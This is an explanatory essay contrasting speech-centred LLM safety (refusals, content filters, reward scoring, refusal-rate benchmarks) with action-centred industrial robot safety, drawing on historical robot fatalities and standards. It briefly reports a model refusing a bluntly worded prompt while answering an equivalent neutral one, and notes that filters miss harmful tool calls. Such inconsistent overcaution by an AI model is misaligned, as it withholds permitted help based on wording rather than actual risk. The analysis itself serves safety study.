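# Why AI safety practice centered on speech rather than action: a comparison with the history of robot safety

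## What is the difference between making speech safe and making action safe?

Industrial robots and large language models (LLMs) can both hurt people, but engineers have tried to prevent this in different ways. An industrial robot is a reprogrammable mechanical arm that moves parts or tools, for instance to weld car bodies. Robot safety practice limits the arm's actions, including where and how fast it may move, how hard it may press and when it must stop. An LLM is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that produces text after training on large amounts of text. LLM safety practice has mostly dealt with what the program writes. This difference mattered little in practice while LLMs only answered questions, but companies now connect them to email accounts, databases and payment systems, where a line of output can delete a record or send money.

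A robot in a fenced cell is the simplest case of making a machine's actions safe. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) describes this arrangement in its *Guidelines For Robotics Safety* (1987). Each gate in the fence has an interlock, a device that prevents a machine from running unless a condition is met. Opening any gate stops all automatic operation of the robot and the machinery around it. Closing the gate does not restart them, and someone has to operate a switch outside the fence to do so.

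The interlock checks only whether the gate is shut, and it stops the arm before the arm can reach anybody. It responds the same way to a mechanic coming to free a jammed part and a visitor who has taken a wrong turn, even if the arm is idle at the far end of the cell. This is crude, and needless stops reduce production, but nobody has to guess at people's intentions or predict where the arm will go next.

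Such a narrow measurement can also mislead. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, the robot chapter of the agency's current technical manual, lists an accident in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Cleaning the reflector restored the signal, and the robot resumed its programmed path and struck the worker. The sensor detected only light, but whoever set up the system had treated its signal as evidence that no one was in the way. The separate switch outside a fence protects against the same mistake, since someone may still be inside the cell when the gate is shut.

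The simplest example of making speech safe is a chatbot refusing a request, which means replying in words that it will not do what the user asked. Asked how to make a bomb, it answers, "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain how OpenAI traditionally trained its models. The training treated every prompt as either safe or unsafe, based on what the user seemed to want, and taught the model to answer safe prompts fully and refuse unsafe ones.

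This safeguard measures the intent that a request's wording suggests, and it acts before the reader gets any information. It doesn't measure what would happen afterwards, such as whether the instructions would work or whether anyone would be nearby when they did. Yuan and colleagues give a pair of prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a fireworks compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutrally worded prompt and refused the blunter one. A factory gate that worked this way would stop the robot only when a visitor's reason for entering seemed suspicious.

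For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the method so that training scored the reply instead of the request. Each reply gets a safety score *s*, for how well it follows a written content policy, and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product, *r* = *h* × *s*. A thorough answer with *h* = 0.9 that seriously breaks the policy (*s* = 0) gets a reward of 0. A partial answer with *h* = 0.6 that fully follows the policy (*s* = 1) gets 0.6. The policy does cover consequences, in particular whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, but the scores are based only on the prompt and the final reply. They estimate a real-world effect from the text, which may be the best anyone can do when the effect depends on what a stranger does next.

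Many services add a content filter, a separate program that screens the model's input, output, or both. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) gives OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard as examples. Each sorts text into fixed categories, such as hate speech or self-harm, and blocks or flags violations. Operators can easily update a filter without retraining the model. However, a filter catches only what its categories cover, and someone has to choose how sensitive to make it, trading missed harm against blocked harmless text.

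### Hazard, risk and safeguard

Machine-safety engineers distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which are used interchangeably in everyday speech. In *Safety of machinery* (2010), the basic standard for machine design from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. A swinging robot arm is always a hazard, but the risk is large if people often walk within reach and small if a fence keeps them out. A safeguard is a physical barrier, such as the fence, or a protective device, such as a light beam that stops the machine. The standard assumes that a hazard will eventually lead to harm if nobody takes protective measures.

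OSHA's manual breaks risk down further, by task. For each task, assessors estimate how bad an injury could be, how often and for how long a worker is in the danger zone, and whether the worker could notice the danger and get out of the way. These estimates determine which safeguards the installation needs.

A refusal rate, the share of test prompts that a model turns down, contains almost none of this. On a pass-or-fail test, a mildly offensive joke can count for as much as instructions for a weapon. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers run on models. It found that 166 of them (79%) relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail proportions, and that only 36 of the 210 distinguished levels of severity.

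As a partial remedy, Yu and colleagues propose weighting the failures by how common each sort of request is in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. These rates are close, but hateful requests are almost three times as common in a large collection of real conversations. The estimated frequency of a request that is made and not refused is therefore about 1 in 100,000 for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate. These estimates measure only how likely a certain kind of text is to appear, not how much damage it does.

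The engineers' definition of harm is too narrow for software. The ISO standard defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and excludes damage to property from its scope. By that definition, a program that wipes a company's customer database causes no harm. For software, the definition also has to include losses of money, data and privacy.

Robot safety ranks words near the bottom of its protective measures. ISO classes signs, signals and written warnings as "information for use". OSHA stated in its guidelines that warning lights and sounds "are not acceptable safeguarding methods", though they may support a real safeguard. Refusals belong in a different class because they withhold something, whereas a warning sign leaves the hazard in place. If a chatbot's only product is text, withholding the text removes the hazard at its source, much as switching off a robot would, so refusing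 in words is the same as not acting. Once the model has a second way of affecting the world, it can refuse in words and still carry out the act.

### How a line of text becomes an action

A software agent is an LLM connected to tools, so that its output changes files, accounts, databases or other systems. The model uses these tools through tool calls, which are structured commands that it writes and other software executes. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, describes the exchange in five steps. The programmer's application sends the model a prompt and a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call. The application runs the matching code, then sends the result back to the model. The model then either replies to the user or returns another tool call, which the application handles in the same way.

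Suppose that one of the tools sends email. In simplified form, the model's output might contain this line:

`send_email(to="bob@example.com", body="We are cancelling the contract.")`

So far the model has only produced text, as it always does, and it cannot send anything by itself. The application reads the name `send_email` and calls the function of that name with the address and the message, and the function sends the email. If the same text had appeared in a chat window, the user would have read a draft and could have discarded it.

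According to *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), people can filter or ignore a harmful text, but a forbidden tool call may have irreversible consequences as soon as it executes. One of the paper's examples is a call that queries a clinical database for patient records. A filter for insults or dangerous recipes would not flag this call, because it contains neither. The same query may be routine when it comes from a doctor treating those patients, but it is a breach of privacy when it comes from an outsider.

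OpenAI recommends a strict mode, which makes sure that each call fits the format the programmer declared. With strict mode on, the email tool will reliably receive an address and a message body, but checking the format does not establish whether Bob ought to get the message either.

The same difficulty arises when a language model controls a physical robot. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand. The instruction to pour is the same in both cases, so a safeguard needs information about the room to tell them apart. The factory fence works without this information, partly because opening the gate stops every automatic motion and partly because so little changes inside the cell. Alexander Robey, a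 colleague of Pappas, notes that robots in the past could often just shut down at preset limits because engineers could anticipate most of the risks.

Speech-centered safety work judges a system by the text it produces, while action-centered safety work judges and limits what the system does to the world. Because a tool call is itself text, the distinction depends on what the safeguard checks, not on whether the system produces words or moves machinery. A program that scans the body of Bob's email for insults is speech-centered, while one that holds back every email to an address outside the company is action-centered and, like the gate, works the same way whatever the reason for the email.

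One robot can have both kinds of safeguard. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report on a system for controlling robots with Google's Gemini models, describes content policies for the robot's conversation, which are meant to prevent hate speech and the disclosure of personal data. It also describes low-level physical safety systems for purposes such as avoiding collisions, and a layer between the two for common-sense constraints on action in places where people live and work. A robot could follow every conversation policy and still knock someone over, so a good result on those policies would be no evidence that the collision system works.

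### The claim and two qualifications

The claim is that safety practice for LLMs formed around speech, whereas robot safety had formed around action, and that this emphasis persisted when LLMs began to act. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on making refusals more constructive, describes LLM safety in similar terms, as traditionally a matter of preventing harmful outputs, most commonly by training models to refuse. Vijay Kumar, the dean of Penn Engineering, speaks more sharply of "guardrails designed for pixels, not physics". If the claim is right, a model can be excellent at refusing harmful requests while its owners know very little about how it will behave with access to the company's accounts.

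The claim that safety practice centered on speech does not hold for all of AI safety. Some researchers studied the actions of learning machines before chatbots became common, and others now test software agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks of agent behavior, 16 of which evaluate failures at the level of actions. Those 16 are a real body of work, but they are a minority even among tests made for agents.

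Developers' written rules cover action as well. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, lists controlling side effects as one way to limit the damage from a model's mistakes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that a model working as an agent should fill in missing details "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". However, these rules are instructions to the model and work only as far as the model follows them, whereas a gate interlock stops a robot whatever its program contains.

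The claim also needs qualifying because speech can do harm even when no tool is involved. One example in the Model Spec is a reply that causes harm simply by complying with a request for self-harm instructions. Ramnauth and colleagues describe a less obvious case, a system that offers calming techniques in a clinic waiting room, where generic or badly judged advice could make a distressed person worse. They add that such harm often builds up over a conversation in which each reply looks acceptable on its own. A person or system has to judge the words themselves, because limits on speed or force would not help and checks on tool calls alone would miss the harm.

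Some speech is also an action. The email to Bob may end a business relationship through what it says. A rule restricting email to outside addresses would not stop an insult to a colleague, and a filter for insults would miss a polite cancellation that nobody had authorized.

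## How did factories first keep robots from killing people?

American factories had used robots for 25 years before the country had a safety standard for them. The first robot in a car plant started work in 1961, taking parts out of a die-casting machine, which forces molten metal into a mold. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) describes the early robots as working mostly in cages or cells, away from people, on heavy, dull or dangerous jobs.

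This separation protected workers as long as the robots ran properly, but they often failed, and then somebody usually had to go inside. *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues, 1982) cites a 1981 Japanese survey of how long robots ran between failures. Three quarters of the robots averaged under 1,000 hours, and 29% averaged under 100 hours, or about four days of continuous work.

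### Williams and Urada

Robert Williams, 25, worked at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where a five-story machine fetched castings from storage shelves. In January 1979 the machine was miscounting its stock, according to HowStuffWorks' *First killer robot was around back in 1979*, so Williams climbed into the shelving to count the parts himself. The machine struck and killed him, then kept running for 30 minutes before his co-workers found him.

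Williams's family said that the machine had no safety mechanisms and didn't make a warning noise, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. The manufacturer, Litton, which lost the family's lawsuit, alleged that Ford had let Williams in without using the lockout, a system for keeping the machine off while someone was inside. *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Sullivan, 1987), a Michigan appeals court opinion, records that allegation and adds that the machine hit Williams from behind. Both sides had money at stake, but in both accounts a person could enter the storage area while the machine was on.

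In July 1981, Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old repairman at Kawasaki Heavy Industries in Japan, went into an off-limits area to fix a malfunctioning robot, which pushed him against another machine and killed him. Accounts differ on whether the robot was already running or Urada hit the "on" switch by accident. Most factory robots of the time repeated movements that a person had stored in them, and such a robot could crush somebody in its path without recognizing a threat. *Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023) quotes the writer Gabriel Hallevy, who claimed that the robot had worked out that pushing Urada away was the best way to eliminate a threat, but this is very unlikely.

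The accident had effects abroad. By June 1982, Britain's Machine Tool Trades Association and Health and Safety Executive had drawn up guidelines for factory robots, according to the newspaper article *Beware of robots!*.

### The 1984 death at a die-casting plant

The best-documented of the early fatal robot accidents happened in Michigan on July 21, 1984. A month later, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US agency that researches workplace injuries, sent an epidemiologist and two engineers to the plant. NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* describes a company with about 280 employees and 24 die-casting machines, two of which had robots. The robot in the accident, a Unimate, took a casting out of the machine, dipped it in a tank to cool it, and put it into a press that trimmed it. The cycle had 27 programmed steps and took about a minute.

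A safety rail ran along two sides of the robot's area. It had a gate with an interlock, so opening the gate would stop the robot. But there was a 32-inch gap between the gate and the die-casting machine, and a 19-inch gap between the far end of the rail and the trim press. A steel pole, four inches thick, stood behind the robot to block the arm if it swung out of control. No other device in the system could detect a person.

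At about 1 p.m. a 34-year-old operator with 15 years' experience in die casting went into this area while the robot was running. He either climbed the rail or walked through one of the gaps. Nobody saw him enter or knows why he did, but he had an air hose with him and may have been clearing scrap metal off the floor. The back end of the robot swung round and pinned him against the pole. The robot stalled, but it kept pressing on his chest because it had not completed its programmed movement.

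A worker at the next station heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. Other workers tried to use the robot's teach pendant, a handheld control for programming it, to free the man, but failed. The director of manufacturing freed him with the other robot's pendant. The man died in the hospital five days later. X-rays showed no crushed bones or organs, but the steady pressure had stopped his heart and breathing, and his brain didn't recover.

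The gate's interlock didn't protect him because he hadn't used the gate. The pole, a safety measure, had created the trap. The robot's stall didn't help either, because a stalled robot can still push.

The operator had finished a one-week course on the robot three weeks earlier, and the course had warned against going in while the robot was running. Fellow workers had seen him inside before and had warned him too. NIOSH concluded that the main factor "may have been the behavior of the victim." In 1985, the International Labour Organization similarly attributed most robot accidents to human error, according to Reuters' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*, though it also wanted designers to build in protection.

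This is partly right, as the man had clearly been warned. But Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, point out that neither he nor the management had noticed the danger between the pole and the back of the robot. He couldn't be expected to avoid a danger he didn't know about. The warnings had also failed at least once already, which is a reason to doubt that more warnings would have worked.

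The company replaced the rails with a chain-link fence that covered the gaps. In its first report, NIOSH called unauthorized entry "impossible" with the new fence. Sanderson and his co-authors, who worked for NIOSH, changed this to "more difficult."

### Why officials called it the first

*Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, a bulletin from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), called the 1984 death the first documented robot death in the United States, "based on information available to NIOSH," which is part of the CDC. Williams had died in the same state five years earlier. NIOSH's reports on the 1984 death don't mention him, and there are two likely reasons.

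One is how the agency heard about deaths. It learned of the 1984 case because a medical examiner reported it to a voluntary alert scheme for deaths involving products, which would miss any death that nobody reported. The other is the definition of a robot. American industry defined it as a reprogrammable manipulator that could do a variety of tasks, which fits a Unimate better than a machine for fetching castings from shelves. The U.S. International Trade Commission noted in a study begun in 1983 that Japan counted hand-operated manipulators and fixed-sequence machines as robots, while the United States didn't. Layne, who also works at NIOSH, now dates the first American robot death to 1979.

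### From advice to standards

NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (December 1984) recommended physical barriers with interlocked gates. As a backup, it recommended motion sensors, light curtains or floor sensors that would stop the robot if somebody crossed the barrier anyway. The die-casting plant had lacked this backup. NIOSH also recommended barriers around posts like the one that trapped the operator, and enough clearance around every moving part. A robot often needs more room than the person it replaces, so fitting one into an old production line can easily create new places for workers to get caught.

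Some of the advice was meant to give workers less reason to go within the robot's reach. Companies were to install instruments that could diagnose faults from a distance. If a worker had to go within reach, a second worker was to stand by to switch the robot off. Supervisors were to let nobody in unless the robot was on hold, powered down or running slowly, and to watch experienced workers in particular, since they might have become complacent.

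The Robotic Industries Association, a trade group, was already drafting a standard, which appeared in 1986 as ANSI/RIA R15.06. NIOSH had written a few pages of recommendations, while the standard covered the whole life of a robot, including how to build, install, modify, test and start it, and how to train the people around it. The 1984 draft matched the strength of the barrier to the size of the hazard. Chains, ropes, railings and painted lines counted only as warnings, and a greater hazard might need a six-foot chain-link fence with an interlocked gate.

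In 1987 OSHA issued its own guidelines and told its inspectors that they could use R15.06 when they evaluated robots. The guidelines class a low railing as an "awareness barrier," acceptable only where the hazard is minimal and a proper fence isn't feasible. The rail at the die-casting plant would not have met that test. Under the guidelines, people should also be able to move any axis of a robot by hand without drive power, which might have spared the rescuers their struggle with the pendants. ISO published its first robot safety standard, ISO 10218, in 1992.

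Sanderson and colleagues reported that some European countries were moving towards less guarding, so that workers wouldn't feel falsely secure and would learn self-discipline, and accepted that workers sometimes climb fences. But the 1984 operator had fresh training and was working behind a weak barrier, and neither had made him careful enough.

### How the safeguards work

To decide where a fence should go, engineers first work out where the robot can go. The robot chapter of OSHA's current technical manual distinguishes four spaces:

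- The maximum space is everything that the robot's moving parts, its tool and the part it is holding could possibly sweep through.
- The restricted space is what remains of this once limiting devices, such as mechanical stops, prevent some of the movement.
- The operating space is the portion that the robot actually uses when it runs its program.
- The safeguarded space is the area inside the fence or the sensors.

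Suppose an arm can reach two meters in every direction. Seen from above, its maximum space is a circle with a radius of two meters plus the length of whatever it is holding. Stops on its base might keep it to the front half of that circle, and its program might use only a quarter. The fence still has to go around the whole front half, with room to spare, because a fault or a new program could send the arm anywhere in it. The same applies to the back of the robot. The operator in 1984 seems to have assumed he was safe because he was outside the area where the arm worked, but he was still within the sweep of a moving part.

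A gate interlock only protects people who come in through the gate, so OSHA wanted fences that nobody could get through, over, under or around. Where a fence would get in the way, such as where workers load parts, a factory can use a light curtain, which is a row of light beams across an opening. The robot stops if anything interrupts a beam. The curtain must be far enough away that the robot stops before a worker can reach it. If stopping takes half a second and a worker walks at 1.6 meters per second, the curtain must be at least 80 centimeters from the danger. OSHA also wanted these devices to be fail-safe, so that a fault in one would not leave a worker exposed.

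**Emergency stops** are buttons or cords placed wherever people may need them, and they override every other control. They are a last resort, because someone has to notice the danger and be able to reach one. Kawaguchi and colleagues mention a worker whom an emergency stop saved from being trapped by a robot. But it couldn't have helped the man in Michigan once the robot had pinned him out of everyone's sight.

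A stopped robot may still have power. If an emergency stop just cut the power, the arm might drop or fling away the part it was holding, so OSHA recommended active braking. According to Kawaguchi and colleagues, some manufacturers' stops cut all the power, some cut only the power to the drives, and others kept the robot powered and held it in place. A robot might also be standing still because its program was waiting for a signal from another machine, and it would start again when the signal came, without anybody touching it. NIOSH wanted trainers to teach workers this rule: "If the robot is stopped, don't assume that it will remain stopped."

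A fence couldn't protect the person who programmed the robot. In the usual method, called teaching, a programmer stood inside the fence, close to the powered arm, moved it from point to point with the teach pendant, and stored each position for the robot to repeat. To protect the programmer, the robot ran in a manual mode at no more than 250 millimeters (10 inches) per second. R15.06 required this limit to hold even if any single foreseeable malfunction occurred.

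The programmer also holds an enabling device, a switch that is often part of the pendant. On the usual modern type, the robot can move only while the switch is in its middle position. It stops if the programmer lets go, and also if they squeeze harder, because a frightened person may clench their hand instead of opening it. Unlike the gate, which stops the robot when a person appears, the enabling device lets the robot move only while a person keeps giving permission.

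In *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*, Helander and Karwan (1987) called the speed limit "clearly arbitrary" and wrote that members of the committees responsible for it recognized this. Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing company, proposed a limit of 6 inches (about 150 millimeters) per second in its draft standard.

Japan recommended a limit of 14 centimeters per second, based on an experiment. Eleven people pressed a button that should have made a robot rise, but it moved towards them instead, and the researchers timed how long they took to let go. The average was 0.53 seconds, and the researchers added two standard deviations to allow for slow reactions, which gave 1.42 seconds. At the recommended speed, the arm would travel about 20 centimeters in that time, which the researchers thought would just keep it off a programmer's face. At the American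 limit of 25 centimeters per second, it would travel 35.5 centimeters.

Most people react much faster than 1.42 seconds, so this doesn't prove that the American limit was unsafe. It does show that the limit's safety depends on how close people stand, which they don't always judge well. In another Japanese experiment that Helander and Karwan describe, students stood at what they thought was the closest safe distance from a moving arm. The median distance was 19.5 centimeters at the highest speed, 46 centimeters per second, and 1.3 centimeters at the lowest, 14 centimeters per second. The arm would have reached them in about 0.42 seconds at the highest speed and 0.09 seconds at the lowest, so they left themselves less time to react to the slow arm.

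**Lockout.** For repairs that don't need power, the safest approach is to cut the power and make sure nobody can restore it. The worker switches off the robot's circuit breaker and locks it off. They also have to deal with stored energy, such as a compressed spring or pressurized air, which can move the arm even after the power is off. A lock on the breaker would have prevented one of the accidents in OSHA's guidelines, in which a fellow employee accidentally tripped the power switch while a maintenance worker was servicing a robot, and the arm struck the worker's hand.

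### What the accident studies found

The early studies are small, and researchers disagree even about what some of them found. One Swedish survey counted 15 accidents among about 270 robots over two and a half years, or about one accident per year for every 45 robots. Kawaguchi and colleagues compared this with industrial presses in Japan, the worst machines there for accidents, which had one per year for every 50. They concluded that robots might be even more dangerous, though they warned against comparing two countries directly. According to them, the Swedish researchers had concluded from the same figures that accidents were rare.

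In a later Swedish study of 36 accidents, 14 happened during normal operation and 15 during repair, programming or setting up, according to Sanderson and colleagues. Helander and Karwan count 13 during programming, maintenance and start-up. They say that in the 14 Sanderson and colleagues class as normal operation, the operator was adjusting the flow of material to the robot, probably from inside its reach. Non-routine work therefore accounts for 15 of the 36 accidents (42%), or 27 (75%) if reaching in to correct the material counts as non-routine. Helander and Karwan doubted how far the study applied to robots, because 28 of the accidents involved manual manipulators.

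The Japanese evidence includes 18 incidents that Kawaguchi and colleagues sorted by cause. Malfunctions during teaching, testing, manual operation, inspection or repair caused 12 of them, and a person carelessly approaching the robot caused only two. All 18 were near misses, although Sanderson and colleagues describe 18 Japanese cases, apparently the same ones, as accidents that caused injury. CDC likewise reported that unauthorized entry accounted for 11.2% of robot injuries in Japan, the same percentage that Kawaguchi and colleagues give for the two careless approaches. If CDC's figure comes from their paper, it describes near misses rather than injuries and rests on two cases.

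The individual Japanese accidents are more informative than the percentages. In one, a worker saw a faulty part on a conveyor. The robot was standing still, so he climbed up and lifted the part out with both hands. This probably tripped a switch that the robot's program was waiting for, and the arm came down on his back. In another, a man switched off the link between a robot and a metal-shaving machine, fixed the machine, and switched the link back on. The arm, which had been idle behind him, extended and crushed him. Sanderson and colleagues compared four Japanese deaths, which seem to include these two, with the one in Michigan. All five victims were experienced, had gone in to fix something they thought was wrong, and were hit from behind.

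Layne's study is the largest. He searched the descriptions in a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless," then read each case to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017. In 32 of them (78%), the robot struck the victim while moving under its own power. In 24 (58.5%), the description mentioned maintenance of the robot. Seventeen of those descriptions included the type of maintenance, and in 12 of those 17 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

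These numbers are probably too low. The search would have missed any death whose description contained none of the keywords, and Layne treats the maintenance figure as a lower bound because some descriptions were too short to mention it. Maintenance appears in 42% of the cases up to 2004 and 73% of the later ones, but the later descriptions were more detailed, so the increase may reflect better record-keeping rather than a real change.

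None of this establishes how dangerous an hour of maintenance is, because nobody counted the hours. Suppose that maintenance made up 10% of the time that people spent within reach of a robot. If it accounted for 58.5% of the deaths, an hour of maintenance would be about 13 times as deadly as an hour of anything else:

(0.585 / 0.10) ÷ (0.415 / 0.90) ≈ 12.7

But if maintenance made up 90% of that time, the same calculation gives about 0.16, so an hour of maintenance would be only about a sixth as deadly. The 90% figure is plausible because nobody is within reach of the robot during production in a well-fenced cell, and people spend nearly all their time near it on maintenance, cleaning or programming.

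For the same reason, the count can't show whether robots became safer. American deaths stayed at seven to nine in each period of five or six years, while yearly robot installations rose from about 50,000 to 400,000, but the installation figures are worldwide, so the comparison doesn't establish that robots became safer. The count also leaves out any deaths that robots prevented by taking over dangerous jobs.

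Designers can still learn a lot from where the deaths happened. A fence protects people during production, when they have little reason to be near the robot. The danger comes when something jams or needs adjusting, because a person has to go in while the ordinary guards are open, switched off or bypassed. Such work can be frequent. At a welding plant that Helander and Karwan studied, operators cleaned the tip of the welding tool about 30 times a day, close to the arm. The plant had no safety gates, floor mats or lockout procedures, and the painted outline of the robot's reach had faded from the floor.

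This is why the standards paid so much attention to teaching and repair, and why a robot needs different safeguards for different tasks. It also explains the appeal of a robot that could protect the people around it. In 1982 Kawaguchi and colleagues argued that factories shouldn't rely on workers alone to avoid accidents, and that robots ought to detect people approaching and respond safely. The technology wasn't ready, and five years later OSHA still advised against relying on ultrasonic, laser and similar proximity detectors unless a specific analysis had shown they were good enough for the job.

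## How can a robot work beside a person without a fence?

A fence keeps people safe by keeping them away, so it rules out any job that a robot and a person must do together. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), which engineers usually call ISO/TS 15066, was written for such jobs. Companies often can't automate a job that needs a robot's strength, precision and endurance as well as a person's skill at tasks that nobody can specify exactly.

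Fences also cost money and take up floor space. A car plant can spread the cost over years of welding the same door, but small manufacturers tend to make small batches of many things. Podgorelec, Uran and colleagues (2023) point out in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* that robot arms have often been uneconomical for small manufacturers. Robot makers therefore began to sell collaborative robots, or cobots, which are mostly light arms with rounded edges and built-in sensors. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, cite studies in which people working with robots needed up to 50% less time per cycle than people working alone. Cobots started from a small share of the market. According to *Flexible sensor concept and an integrated collision sensing for efficient human-robot collaboration*, traditional industrial robots made up more than 95%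 of those installed worldwide between 2017 and 2019.

ISO/TS 15066 describes four methods of working without a fence, and a company can combine them. In the simplest, the **safety-rated monitored stop**, the robot runs normally while it is alone, stops when somebody enters the shared area, and stays still until they leave. *Trends of Human-Robot Collaboration in Industry Contexts* describes **hand guiding**, in which the arm gives way when pushed, so a person can steer it by hand.

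Protecting people from an arm that moves by itself is harder when they are close to it. **Speed and separation monitoring** slows or stops the robot before it can touch anyone. **Power and force limiting** lets the robot touch people, but not hard enough to injure them.

Some of the old rules still apply. If the control system detects a failure in one of its safety-related parts, the robot must stop and stay stopped until someone outside the shared area deliberately restarts it. Workers must be able to stop the robot with a single action or have a clear way out. ISO lets companies leave out the enabling device, a switch that the programmer holds, but only if the robot's limits on speed, force or range are always on and strict enough for programming and repair work.

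### Keeping a safe distance

For speed and separation monitoring, something has to measure where the person is. Separate observing equipment in the cell usually does this, as Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, describe. It may be a laser scanner, a set of cameras or a pressure-sensitive floor. The control system compares the measured distance with the smallest distance at which the robot could still stop in time. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give ISO's formula for that distance:

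S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sh is how far the person can walk before the robot has stopped. It equals the person's speed multiplied by the robot's reaction time plus its stopping time.
- Sr is how far the robot moves during its reaction time, before it starts to brake.
- Ss is how far the robot moves while braking. If it brakes steadily, this is half its speed multiplied by the stopping time.
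- C is the intrusion distance, or how far a hand or other body part can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- Zd is the possible error in the person's measured position.
- Zr is the possible error in the robot's position.

The formula covers the worst case, in which the person and the robot move straight toward each other. If the sensors don't measure the person's speed, the system has to assume one. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, give it as 1.6 meters per second, or 2.0 when the person is within half a meter. They also quote a rule for the intrusion distance of light-beam sensors, C = 8(d − 14), where d is the sensor's detection capability in millimeters. A capability of 30 millimeters gives an intrusion distance of 128 millimeters.

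Suppose a person walks at 1.6 meters per second towards a robot moving at 1.0 meter per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, and C, Zd and Zr add up to 0.31 meters. If the robot moves at only 0.5 meters per second and brakes equally hard, it stops in 0.15 seconds. The distances in meters are:

| | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement (Sh) | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 | 1.6 × 0.25 = 0.40 |
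| Robot's movement while reacting (Sr) | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| Robot's movement while braking (Ss) | 1.0 × 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.15 ÷ 2 = 0.04 |
| C + Zd + Zr | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Total | 1.20 | 0.80 |

Halving the robot's speed lets the person come 40 centimeters closer. Only 16 of those centimeters come from the robot's own shorter path. The other 24 come from the person, who has less time to walk into danger because the slower robot stops sooner. (Something similar holds for software, where the delay before anyone can stop a program matters as much as what the program is doing.)

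A control system can repeat this calculation continuously, so the robot can slow down gradually as somebody approaches instead of halting at a fixed line. With the same braking and the same margins, the distance for a robot moving at speed v is:

S = 0.47 + 0.58v + 0.15v²

The robot can move at 1.0 meter per second when the person is 1.2 meters away, and at about 0.76 meters per second when the person is 1.0 meter away. Even a robot that is barely moving needs roughly half a meter of separation, because the reaction time and the measurement errors remain. If the person comes any closer, the robot has to stop, so the method is a poor fit for work in which a person and a moving arm handle the same part.

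The sensor also needs enough range. Himmelsbach and colleagues mention a commercial robot skin that detects objects only two to five centimeters away. A person walking at 1.6 meters per second covers five centimeters in about 0.03 seconds, which is less than the reaction time in the example.

Most of these systems also can't tell a person from anything else that moves, so a self-driving cart delivering parts slows the robot just as a worker would. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose letting carts come closer than people, since hitting a cart would cost only money. They considered using a pressure-sensitive floor to tell the two apart by weight, but one human foot can carry 25 to 60 kilograms and one cart wheel 50 to 200, so the ranges overlap. Thermal cameras worked better and picked out a person up to four meters away, although clothing weakens the signal. Treating carts differently would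 save time, but it gives up an advantage of the old gate interlock, which stopped the robot for anyone and anything. If the system mistook a person for a cart, it would let the robot get too close to that person.

Podgorelec and colleagues tried the method on a heavier industrial arm that can lift 25 kilograms. A laser scanner monitored the area from outside the arm's reach. The monitoring system had a copy of the robot's program, so it could calculate where the arm was about to be, but it had to predict the person's path from recent movements. The first experiment used a dummy, and the early experiments with a human kept a table between the human and the robot. Video recordings confirmed that the system was safe, but only within limited ranges of robot and human speed.

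### Limiting the force of a collision

For closer work, a company can use power and force limiting. ISO distinguishes transient contact, where the robot bumps into a body part that can move away, from quasi-static contact, where it traps the body part against something. The robot in the 1984 Michigan accident trapped the operator this way.

A robot working beside a person without a fence has to be moving slowly enough to limit the force of a collision before it touches anyone. Detecting the collision and stopping helps to free somebody who is trapped, but it comes too late to soften the first blow, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han, Park and colleagues (2024) swung a weight at volunteers' shoulders and thighs and found that the force peaked after 29 to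 41 milliseconds on average. A robot that needs 300 milliseconds to stop can do little to reduce that peak.

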